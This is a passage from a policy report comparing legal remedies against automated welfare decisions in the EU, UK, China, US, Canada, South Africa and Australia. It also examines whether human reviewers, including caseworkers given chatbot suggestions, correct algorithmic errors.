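The amendments did not change Article 86, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. This argument is weak in practice because the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is among those postponed, and an agency can therefore reply that no welfare system legally has that status yet. The claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

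Even if the claimant won that point, Article 111 would still be an obstacle. If a system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin, no part of the regulation applies to the organisation using it unless the design changes significantly on or after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Every system running today would therefore seem to be exempt for now. No court has settled the question, but a claimant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

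| AI system used to decide public benefits | When Article 86 is likely to be usable |
|---|---|
| In use before 2 December 2027 and unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| In use before that date and significantly redesigned on or after it | From the redesign |
| First used on or after 2 December 2027 | From its first use |

The postponement also delays the duties to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide their case and to keep logs. Until those duties begin, a person may not know there is anything to ask about, and an agency may lack the records to answer. An agency can gain more than two years of exemption by launching a system in November 2027 instead of January 2028. The exemption also covers later copies of a product that somebody first used before the deadline, as long as its design stays the same.

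For now, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR. Even after 2027 it will matter more for simple programs, because it applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a separate package of data law changes. The draft replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Under the draft, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Business groups welcomed the greater legal certainty.

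The change would probably be modest for public bodies. The CJEU already treats Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, and most agencies would still need an authorising law with safeguards. The contract clause matters more to banks and insurers. Rewriting a right as a permission could still influence later judgments, because the CJEU relied on the article's purpose as well as its wording.

EU governments seem to have rejected the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR early. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that the governments' first compromise text appeared to remove them. A later draft restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The same draft barred public authorities from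 using a proposed exemption from the duty to inform people about their data.

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes changes on AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but none to Article 22. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft from June kept most of the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions can start only then. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the institutions agree to change it.

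### The Dutch court that struck down SyRI

People in Europe can also rely on human rights law, which protects them from some systems that don't make decisions themselves. One example is System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government tool for finding benefit, tax and labour fraud. It let agencies combine up to 17 categories of records about the residents of a chosen area, including their income, debts, housing and benefits. Software compared the records with a risk model, and inspectors reviewed the people it flagged. If the inspectors confirmed the suspicion, they sent the agencies a risk report, which could lead to an investigation but did not stop any payment.

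Civil-rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued the Dutch state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was an important aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to them. It also had no duty to tell people individually that it had analysed their data or reported them as a risk.

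This secrecy decided the case, because the judges could not check whether the model was sound or whether it discriminated against people in poorer neighbourhoods, where the government had used it. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report about them. The court found it enough that a report significantly affected a person's private life, so it did not need to decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22.

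The ruling did not ban risk scores, and a more open system with better safeguards might have passed. It came from a first-instance court, though the government did not appeal. It still shows that a court can strike down a whole system because it is opaque, even if nobody proves they were wrongly flagged. An appeal against one flag could not have achieved that, but the case took about two years and needed well-organised claimants.

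### United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with four new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22 banned significant decisions without human involvement unless an exception applied. The new articles generally permit them, but the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

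Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. An automated decision that uses such data needs either explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a substantial public interest. These rules protect many people who claim disability benefits, but a family receiving Child Benefit usually gets only the general safeguards.

Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording is better than the EU's because it shows that the quality of the involvement matters. But ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. Under the regulator's older guidance, reviewers should weigh the case and have the authority to change the result. The regulator planned new guidance on the changed rules for 2026.

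Under another exception, British agencies that assign people risk categories to detect false claims on public money may withhold a person's category if disclosing it would stop the system working effectively. As with other secret scores, this secrecy is harder to defend once the category leads to a suspended payment.

UK social security law has let computers make decisions since 1998, provided an official is responsible for operating them. Claimants can ask for reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, regardless of whether a computer or a person made the decision. For most claimants, this older route matters more than data protection law because a tribunal can replace the decision.

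### China

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, requires organisations that make automated decisions using personal data to be transparent and treat people fairly. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, they can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

The law expressly covers state bodies, so a red health code issued after that date would seem to qualify. But it also lets agencies process data without consent to carry out their legal duties or respond to a public health emergency, and they need not notify people if doing so would impede their duties. Article 24 does not say what happens after a refusal, and a guard could still have turned away somebody who refused a red code.

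In principle, a person whose request is rejected can sue, but Article 24 has not led to a well-known ruling against a public body. When the Zhengzhou depositors' health codes turned red, seven months after the law took effect, the party disciplined the officials instead. When a state body breaks the law, a higher authority usually orders a correction and punishes those responsible, so the state decides whether to act.

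Since July 2021 the Administrative Penalty Law has required agencies that gather evidence with automatic equipment, such as traffic cameras, to have the equipment legally and technically checked and to publish its location. They must also inform people promptly and make it easy for them to look up the evidence and respond. These duties are much clearer than those in Article 24, but they cover only penalties, such as fines.

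### United States

The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take a person's property without due process. Benefits count as property once someone meets the legal conditions for them, although the Supreme Court has left open whether first-time applicants are covered. Affected people can demand notice and a chance to be heard. The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* determines the timing and form of both. This right covers human and automated decisions alike, so an agency can't avoid it by disputing how much its software did.

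The largest exception to due process protection is for changes that apply to everyone. In *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), Congress had reduced an allowance in the food stamp calculation from 20 to 18 per cent of earnings, and Massachusetts sent out a general notice that did not tell each household its new amount. The Supreme Court upheld the notice by six votes to three, because people have no constitutional right to stop a legislature from changing the rules. A claimant must therefore show that the agency applied a rule wrongly, or adopted it unlawfully, as in Arkansas.

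The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many data matches that use federal records to check eligibility for federal benefits. Before cutting somebody's payment, the agency must independently verify what the match suggests, tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, normally 30 days. The agency's data board can waive verification for some simple and reliable data, and the agency may act sooner to protect public health or safety.

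This rule is nearly forty years old and would have prevented much of what went wrong with Child Benefit. An American agency with the same passenger data would have had to look for other evidence and then wait before stopping a payment. HMRC adopted almost the same procedure in its second rollout. But the act has large gaps. It excludes many tax matches, and it generally doesn't cover a state that compares its own claims with its own employers' reports, as Michigan did, because the state doesn't need federal records to do so.

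Current federal AI policy adds little that a claimant can enforce. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. By April 2026 federal agencies had to test such systems, assess their impact, provide human oversight and offer timely human review and appeal where appropriate, or stop using them. Agencies' chief AI officers can waive these requirements. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that had also told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The current memorandum does not bind the states, which run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, and it excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

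### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal order to federal departments. It has applied since April 2020, and a 2025 revision gave older systems until 24 June 2026 to comply. It covers software that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one, whether the software uses simple rules or machine learning. It exempts national security systems and does not apply to provincial governments, which run most social assistance.

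Before launch, a department answers a published questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are easy to reverse, while level IV decisions have very serious and permanent effects. The software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where a refusal must also come with an explanation. Outside experts must review systems at every level except the lowest. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge the decision.

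Tiered safeguards fit the harm an error can do better than a single rule for all automated decisions. An agency can approve small grants instantly and keep its reviewers for cases where a mistake would do lasting damage. The weakness is that departments score their own systems, so a system that belongs at level III gets weaker safeguards if its department places it at level II. Publishing the answers behind each score lets outsiders challenge it. A person can cite the directive in a complaint or a court case, but the government enforces it mainly through internal management.

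### Adding a nominal human

Suppose an agency's software compares two sets of records and proposes whose payments to suspend. The agency says that a clerk makes the decisions. The clerk approves 200 proposals a day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each, and has never rejected one. For each proposal, the screen shows a name and the word "mismatch".

| Law | What triggers the right | Would the clerk's approval remove it? |
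|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing | Probably not, after SCHUFA |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed AI system | No, but a simple data match probably isn't AI |
| UK rules of 2026 | No meaningful human involvement | It should not, unless ministers define it as meaningful |
| China, Article 24 | For refusal, a decision made only by automated means | Possibly |
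| US due process | The government takes away property | No |
| Canada's directive | Software makes the decision or assists | No |

The EU answer is less certain than the SCHUFA judgment may suggest. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, lawyers had long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22. The CJEU avoided the problem by treating the score as the decision, and it stressed that three parties were involved. If one agency both runs the software and employs the clerk, it holds all the information, which removes one of the court's reasons but not the other, that the result depends heavily on the software. The EU's data protection authorities also state in their guidelines that organisations cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. After the judgment, Hamburg's regulator drew attention to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to take,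 according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

HMRC's first rollout, in which staff suspended payments based on little more than a Home Office match, resembles SCHUFA more closely. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the match itself might have been the decision, although British courts no longer have to follow new CJEU rulings. HMRC's second rollout began a month after the new UK rules took effect. In most cases, its staff check payroll records and read replies before they stop payments, which is much better evidence of meaningful involvement than their power to stop a payment.

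In all these cases the agency holds the evidence. A claimant cannot see how long the clerk spent on the case, what the screen showed or how often clerks disagreed with the software. A court or regulator should therefore ask the agency for those records, and treat their absence as a reason to doubt its account.

A genuine human decision can be wrong for the same reasons as an automated one. Michigan's agency later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled. A right limited to solely automated decisions would not have covered those cases.

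A designer can give the same notice, with the data and their source, whenever software supplied the grounds for an adverse decision. The agency would not have to argue about whether a person or the software made the final decision, and the affected person could start checking the facts at once. The case for the narrower trigger is reasonable, because almost every official uses software and explaining every calculation would be expensive. But limiting the duty to adverse decisions removes most of that expense, since people rarely need a long explanation of a payment they received.

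## What an appeal must be able to change

Many laws that let people contest an automated decision barely specify what the person hearing the challenge must be able to do. In South Africa, people who are refused the grant for poor working-age adults can appeal to an independent tribunal, but about 99 per cent of their appeals fail.

One person refused the grant said that their mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes used their bank account to collect the money. Suppose R700 arrives this way in one month. The grant is for people with no more than R624 a month, and the software counts every deposit as the account holder's own income, so it refuses. An appeal that could put this right needs the power

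1. to accept evidence that the agency did not have;
2. to consult a source other than the disputed data;
3. to decide afresh whether the person qualifies, and award the grant;
4. to question the rule as well as how the agency applied it;
5. to pay the person, or lift a restriction, while the appeal is pending.

The software can't determine what a deposit was for, so the applicant needs to supply new evidence, such as a bank statement showing that the R700 left the account two days later. Someone then has to read that evidence instead of rerunning the query that led to the refusal. A reviewer who may only check whether the agency followed its procedure would have to conclude that it did.

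The fourth power, to review the policy itself, is easy to overlook. If the agency's policy is that all deposits count as income, proof that the money was the mother's makes no difference. The applicant needs a reviewer who can ask whether that policy is a correct interpretation of the law. Tribunals usually can't strike down a regulation, but they can often interpret one and disregard an internal policy that contradicts it.

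### South Africa's monthly checks

The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as a pandemic measure for unemployed adults. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people aged 18 to 59. About 8 million people receive it, and the government has extended it until March 2028, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides every month who qualifies. Its software compares applicants with the population register and with records of tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. May (2026) reported in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* that the government also contracts commercial banks to check applicants' incomes. These checks match data and then apply a simple threshold.

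In April 2022 new regulations required people to apply online, gave the bank check priority over other records and lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. After a lawsuit by Black Sash, a civil-society group, the government raised the limit to R624. The limit has not changed since, although the official food poverty line is now R855.

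A check against a government database can go wrong because the record is out of date. It may still list somebody as employed a year after the job ended. When a check of bank data goes wrong, the bank's figure is usually accurate, but the software misinterprets it.

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. In 71 per cent of refusals, the reason was that another source of income had been found. Respondents who had failed the bank check described 230 deposits. Of these, 109 were occasional help, much of it apparently from within the same household, 51 were money held for somebody else, and only 31 were pay for work. These are respondents' own accounts, given to a think tank that was suing the government over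 the grant, so the survey may understate earnings. Even so, the software could not distinguish wages from other deposits, such as a loan for a relative's medicine.

### An appeal that repeated the checks

In the first months people could appeal by email, and SASSA at one point had about 60,000 such appeals. In August 2021 the government moved appeals online and barred new evidence. Regulation 6 kept both restrictions and gives applicants 90 days to appeal. It also has the minister appoint an independent tribunal. Under regulation 6(c), an appellant "may not submit any evidence or information which was not provided" with the application.

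The application form accepted only answers to its questions and had no place to upload anything else, so applicants could not explain a deposit at the first stage. Because they had not explained it then, they could not do so at the second stage.

The tribunal's members are independent professionals from outside the department and the agency, according to The Citizen. Their independence did little for appellants, because the process only repeated the same bank and database checks. Of the people in the survey who had applied, 84 per cent had appealed at least once, and only 5.3 per cent had ever won. The sample left out everyone who had received the grant in all three months, including anyone whose appeal had solved the problem, so the success rate among all appellants may be higher.

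An answer could take another 90 days. Someone who was refused in January and appealed at once might hear in April, after three more monthly decisions based on the same faulty record.

### What the High Court changed

The Institute for Economic Justice, where Howson and colleagues work, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023. The High Court in Pretoria ruled for them on 23 January 2025 in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

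By then the state had conceded that the appeal was too narrow and that appellants should be able to file further evidence and get a complete rehearing on the merits. It used this concession to defend the rest of the system. The National Treasury argued that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income available, and that a wider appeal would help anyone the check wrongly excluded.

That argument has some merit, because a crude automatic filter followed by a good appeal can cost less than deciding every case carefully, if the filter makes few mistakes and the appeal is quick. But Judge Leonard Twala thought the delay between application and appeal would be too long for people this poor. He agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, but found that the checks excluded eligible people and that the government had kept the checks to save money.

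The judge corrected regulation 6(c) by deleting the word "not", so that appellants may submit evidence they had not provided before. He also declared the bank and database checks invalid and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He required "income" to mean regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to mean regular money that benefits the recipient and that they have a legal right to receive. On that definition, the church members' payments would not count.

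| Power | Under regulation 6 | If the High Court's order stands |
|---|---|---|
| Accept new evidence | Barred | Allowed |
| Use another source | The tribunal repeats the same checks | The checks are invalid, leaving the applicant's declaration and a questionnaire |
| Decide afresh | Only on the old record | The state accepts the principle, but the order doesn't spell it out |
| Question the rule | Any deposit can count as income | The court corrected the definition but gave the tribunal no new power |
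| Pay while the appeal is pending | No payment | No change |

Another gap in the order is that it adds SASSA's offices to the regulation on applications but not to the one on appeals. Appeals would still have to go through the electronic platform, so somebody who applied at a counter because they had no smartphone would need one to appeal. Black Sash has asked for in-person help with both applications and appeals, according to Daily Maverick (2025).

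The government appealed. Twala gave permission in March 2025 because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends a court's order in South Africa, so the old rules stayed in place. Meanwhile, the Treasury pressed SASSA to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and pensioners, according to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026).

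### The 33 per cent and the 99 per cent

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Jason Brickhill, the applicants' lawyer, told the judges that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33 per cent of applicants and that the tribunal refused 99 per cent of about a million appeals a month (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

Brickhill attributed the first figure only to "some of the sources". It is close to an estimate in the High Court's judgment, which came from a 2021 report by SALDRU, a university research unit, and a team at the Treasury itself. They calculated that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent. This is a false-alarm rate, which differs from the share of refusals that are wrong. According to the report, almost all refusals could be wrong.

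The researchers based the estimate on how often South Africans change jobs and on officials' statement that their unemployment data were more than a year or two old. They did not check individual cases. The estimate predates the April 2022 rules, which gave the bank check priority. No comparable figure covers the present system's errors, so the 33 per cent is better read as evidence that outdated records can do great damage than as today's error rate.

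The 99 per cent is a share of appeals, not people, and somebody refused every month can appeal every month. The department's own numbers are similar. In 2024 it said it had approved about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals, and about 112,000 appeals in the latest financial year. Since 112,000 is only 1.1 per cent of 10 million, the two figures probably cover different periods.

Brickhill called the refusal rate "a massive red flag". The department official in charge of appeals attributed it to better data validation, and added that most appellants now realised that appealing might not help them. We can't tell from the rate which of them is right, because a review based on the same records as the original decision will nearly always agree with it, whether the records are right or wrong. In Israel's phone-tracked quarantine, where people could challenge the location data, about two-thirds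 of objections succeeded.

### "Administrative paralysis"

allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports that Herman van Eeden, representing the department and SASSA, told the judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". The grant is temporary relief, awarded a month at a time, so the checks have to be fast. He also warned that payments would stop while SASSA redesigned the programme.

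The judges mostly asked about access. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at SASSA's offices. The state's lawyers pointed to self-service kiosks there, and Brickhill replied that SASSA had only piloted them at some offices. Press Portal's *SRD Grant Future In Spotlight As Treasury Challenges Court Order* (2026) reports that the department had argued in writing that applicants' complaints on X proved they could get online. But people who can't get online can't complain on X, so the complaints don't show how many people lack access.

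Van Eeden admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that SASSA tells applicants why it refused them, so they can correct the database and appeal. Twala had called it absurd to make applicants responsible for the government's own records. Correcting the database could work for someone whom the unemployment fund still lists as a claimant, if the fund responds promptly. It doesn't help the person whose mother sews, because the R700 did arrive and the bank's record is already correct.

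The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled when officials briefed Parliament on 25 November 2026. The department has prepared a policy for a permanent basic income but can't finalise it until the court rules. If the court rules for the state, the old appeal could continue, although the state has said it doesn't oppose a wider one.

The High Court's reasoning does not require people to decide all 15 million cases. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (The Conversation, 2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley makes the related point that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but the government has to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements. No person needs to look at the cases the software approves. A real appeal adds work only for the refusals that people dispute.

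### Formulas that assessors can't override

Two Australian schemes let people give their facts to an assessor but limit how anyone can use them. Support at Home, which funds help for older people in their own homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight ongoing funding levels, worth between about $11,000 and $78,000 a year. At launch, the assessor could not override the level, even if it was clearly too low.

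An older person can ask for the decision to be reconsidered and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which provides merits review. If the assessor wrongly recorded that the person can shower alone, the tribunal can correct the answer, and the level may rise. But where legislation fixes the formula, the tribunal must use it. If every answer is right but the formula gives too little weight to dementia, for example, a fresh decision will come out at the same level.

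Under a 2024 law, Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, is to base budgets on an assessment of needs instead of a planner's judgement about each item. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported that software would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The tribunal would lose the power to change a plan or restore funding, and could only send the case back for another assessment. At the time, the government intended to start phasing in the new plans from the middle of 2026.

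Sending a case back helps somebody whose assessment was careless, but not if the second assessor uses the same tool, gets the same answers and reaches the same budget. The person could be reassessed several times without anybody deciding whether the budget meets their needs.

The government argues that a formula sets budgets consistently. When planners use their judgement, two people with the same needs can get very different budgets, and the more articulate one probably does better. If a tribunal rewrites budgets one at a time, some of that inequality returns, in favour of people who can manage an appeal.

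A limited override would preserve much of the formula's consistency. The assessor or tribunal could depart from the formula only where it omits or clearly undervalues a need, and would have to record that need. If hundreds of overrides involved the same need, the agency would know which part of the formula to fix. Reviewers with this power might still defer to the software, but without it their disagreement would go unrecorded.

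### Paying people while they wait

Paying people automatically while they appeal would be very expensive in South Africa. At the time of the hearing, about 8.5 million of the 15 million people on the system were receiving the grant. Most of the other 6.5 million or so would have reason to appeal if appealing were free and brought them R370 a month. Paying all of them would cost about R2.4 billion a month, or R29 billion a year, compared with a budget of R33.6 billion for the whole grant in 2024/25.

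A narrower rule would be affordable. SASSA could keep paying people who received the grant last month but were excluded by a new match. The American hearings before termination protected the same group, people who already had the benefit and had planned around it. New applicants could receive interim payments once they had produced a document that, if genuine, would refute the reason for refusal. For everyone else, a short deadline would do more good than interim payment. If appeals were decided within two weeks, an eligible person would lose at most half a month's grant, compared with up to three months' under the present limit.

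A person who receives interim payments and then loses the appeal also owes that money back. The Institute for Economic Justice (2024) objected to amendments that let the government recover money from people it later finds ineligible, because the eligibility checks are unreliable. The risk of having to repay the money after an honest appeal could deter eligible people from appealing. An agency could recover money only from people who submitted something false.

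### Keeping a real appeal affordable

Appeals that accept new evidence need more staff. A million appeals a month, at ten minutes each, would take about 167,000 hours, or 1,100 reviewers working 150 hours a month. More people would appeal if appeals worked, and one round from all 6.5 million people without the grant would occupy more than 7,000 reviewers for a month. The state's fear of paralysis is therefore reasonable if every refusal leads to a new appeal every month.

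Much of this work is avoidable, because the same person should not have to prove the same fact twelve times a year. In June 2020 SASSA updated its unemployment insurance data and began paying people it had previously declined, before it had organised appeals. Appeals could correct the data in a similar way, one person at a time. When an appellant shows that a job ended, the tribunal would send its decision to the unemployment fund, and SASSA's software would ignore the old entry until the fund had corrected it. In the extreme case where the same million people appeal every month and each has to win only once a year, about 90 reviewers could do the work of 1,100.

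A short list of acceptable documents would keep each case to a few minutes.

| Reason for refusal | Document that could settle it | What to correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Database shows a job or unemployment benefit | Letter or payslip showing when it ended | The unemployment fund's record |
| Database shows student aid | College letter saying that the person has left | The student-aid record |
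| Deposits above R624 | Bank statement showing the money passed on, or a signed explanation | The software's treatment of similar deposits |
| Identity check failed | Identity document shown at an office | The population register or the photo on file |

Deposits are the hardest cases, because a signed explanation may be false and few informal loans leave any paperwork. The software could sort some of them itself if it looked at more than one month. According to allAfrica, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants argued in their papers to the appeal court that one month's data can't show whether money is regular. Averaged over three months, a single R700 deposit comes to R233 a month, well under the limit. Averaging would also cause some wrong payments to people who had just found work. A new worker earning R1,500 a month would average R500 in the first month and R1,000 in the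 second, and so would wrongly receive the grant for one month. Somebody earning R2,000 would fail the test in the first month.

The Treasury's concern about fraud is strongest here, because a bank's figures are harder to fake than an applicant's letter. It told the High Court that without the bank check, the grant would in effect go to everybody. But the check would still screen every application, and only people who disputed a result would need to explain it. SASSA could then verify a random sample of the explanations it accepted and look for the same letter or phone number in many appeals. This would catch organised fraud better than reading each case more slowly.

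The amount of proof required should depend on what is at stake. A false explanation that gets past SASSA for a month costs R370, and a long investigation could easily cost more. An Australian home-care package can be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year, so a home visit or a second assessment is a reasonable expense to get the decision right.

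## Whether human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes

Reviewers who can change a computer's decision may rarely do so. Clerks in Polish job centres could overrule the software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but they accepted its result in 99.4 per cent of cases.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to defer to a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A clerk who sees the word "mismatch" may overlook the payslip that explains it. People also overrule correct outputs, sometimes only for claimants they like. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from a risk score. When the judges overruled it, 90 per cent of them did worse than the score would have done, and the other 10 per cent did better.

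A check by a person improves accuracy only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. Suppose the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong results, and they overrule a share *w* of its right ones. Then

errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If the software gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, and reviewers correct half of those errors but wrongly change 2 per cent of the correct decisions, the error rate falls to 6.8 per cent. If they wrongly change 5 per cent of the correct decisions, it falls only to 9.5 per cent. If those same reviewers check software that gets only 2 per cent of cases wrong, they raise the error rate to 5.9 per cent.

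### Policies that rely on a person

Governments rarely ask for evidence that human reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that provide for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to wrong outputs and overrule right ones, and explaining the outputs to them does not reliably help. The policies can even make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who approves its results.

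Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its form of oversight works. The public would then review both claims. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, similarly argues that policymakers should regulate the whole system of people and software instead of just inserting a person. Yet keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI (Spatola 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*).

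### Poland's three profiles

Poland used its profiling software from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and chose from fixed lists of answers, with 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The software scored the answers and assigned the person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2 per cent of people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, which gave access to the least help.

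The clerks were supposed to decide, but many treated the computer's answer as final, and the rules made it difficult to change somebody's profile, though some clerks did. A clerk could presumably also get a different profile by choosing a different answer in the interview, which would not count as overruling the computer. The 0.6 per cent figure may therefore understate how often clerks intervened.

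That figure is still very low. If the software misjudged 5 per cent of people, clerks could have corrected at most about an eighth of its mistakes, even if every change they made was right. They also could not correct the software's design. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the Polish legislation and the algorithm meant to implement it. A clerk who checked each profile against the software's own rules would have repeated those discrepancies.

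### Experiments with caseworkers

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set in advance how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21.

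The caseworkers got 49 per cent of the answers right on their own, 57 per cent with the worst chatbots and only 76 per cent with chatbots that were right at least 96 per cent of the time. They said they followed about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and their agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality. Their impression of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

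Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, where caseworkers working alone were right 75 per cent of the time and those with a wrong suggestion about 30 per cent. Across all 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time alone, 73 per cent after a right suggestion and about 19 per cent after a wrong one. In the formula, *c* is therefore 19 per cent and *w* is 27 per cent. At those rates, caseworkers using a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time would get about 67 per cent of these questions right, far more than they did alone but far fewer than the chatbot.

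Officials who decide food-stamp cases every day might do better than these caseworkers, who cover many programmes, had to work without manuals or search engines, and typically spent under 40 seconds on a question.

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Colorado with eight officials who decide unemployment claims. The officials wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers for 200 past claims, using a language model's drafts in some weeks and working without them in others. Quality reviewers who did not know when the drafts had been used saw no clear difference. The model saved an average of 4 seconds per claim, well within chance, because on complex claims the officials spent the time they had saved on editing. Yet all eight called the tool useful, so an agency that only surveyed its staff would have judged it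 a success. The tool used a small 2024 model that the agency could run on its own secure system, and a stronger model might have helped more.

People did much better with an algorithm in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial covering 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers chose which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Simulations suggest that the teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have, but this is less certain because the law did not allow a trial in which decisions were made by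 the score alone.

The score did not answer the question the teams had to decide, so they could not simply copy it. They also had information the software lacked, such as what the caller had just alleged. Their notes suggest that having the score led them to talk more about family structure and recent changes at home. By contrast, a reviewer whose screen proposes "refuse" already has a complete answer and much less reason to look further.

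### Designing the reviewer's job

Reviewers should record a provisional result before they see the software's result. In an online experiment about meals, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that designs that made people think first, including one that asked for their own answer before showing the software's, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least.

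Forming a judgement before seeing an algorithm's answer does not remove the bias towards that answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants rated an answer before and after consulting a language model. They moved towards the model's guess even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Those who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. A review screen could therefore show the best case for the claimant beside a proposed refusal.

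Software can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that withholding some predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones. But the clinicians then missed more real cases, perhaps because they took a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Someone reviewing a benefits case could make the same mistake when the software shows no flag.

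The evidence for a minimum time per case is less direct. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). In the Colorado trial, quality reviewers preferred questions written by officials working without the model or a backlog in 56 per cent of comparisons, and the questions the agency had actually sent in 26 per cent. Extra time may be the reason, but the agency had also picked the officials, and they knew that somebody was watching. Reviewers can easily wait out a timer on the screen, so a cap on daily cases is a better way to set the minimum. At ten minutes each, a reviewer can handle about 45 cases in a working day.

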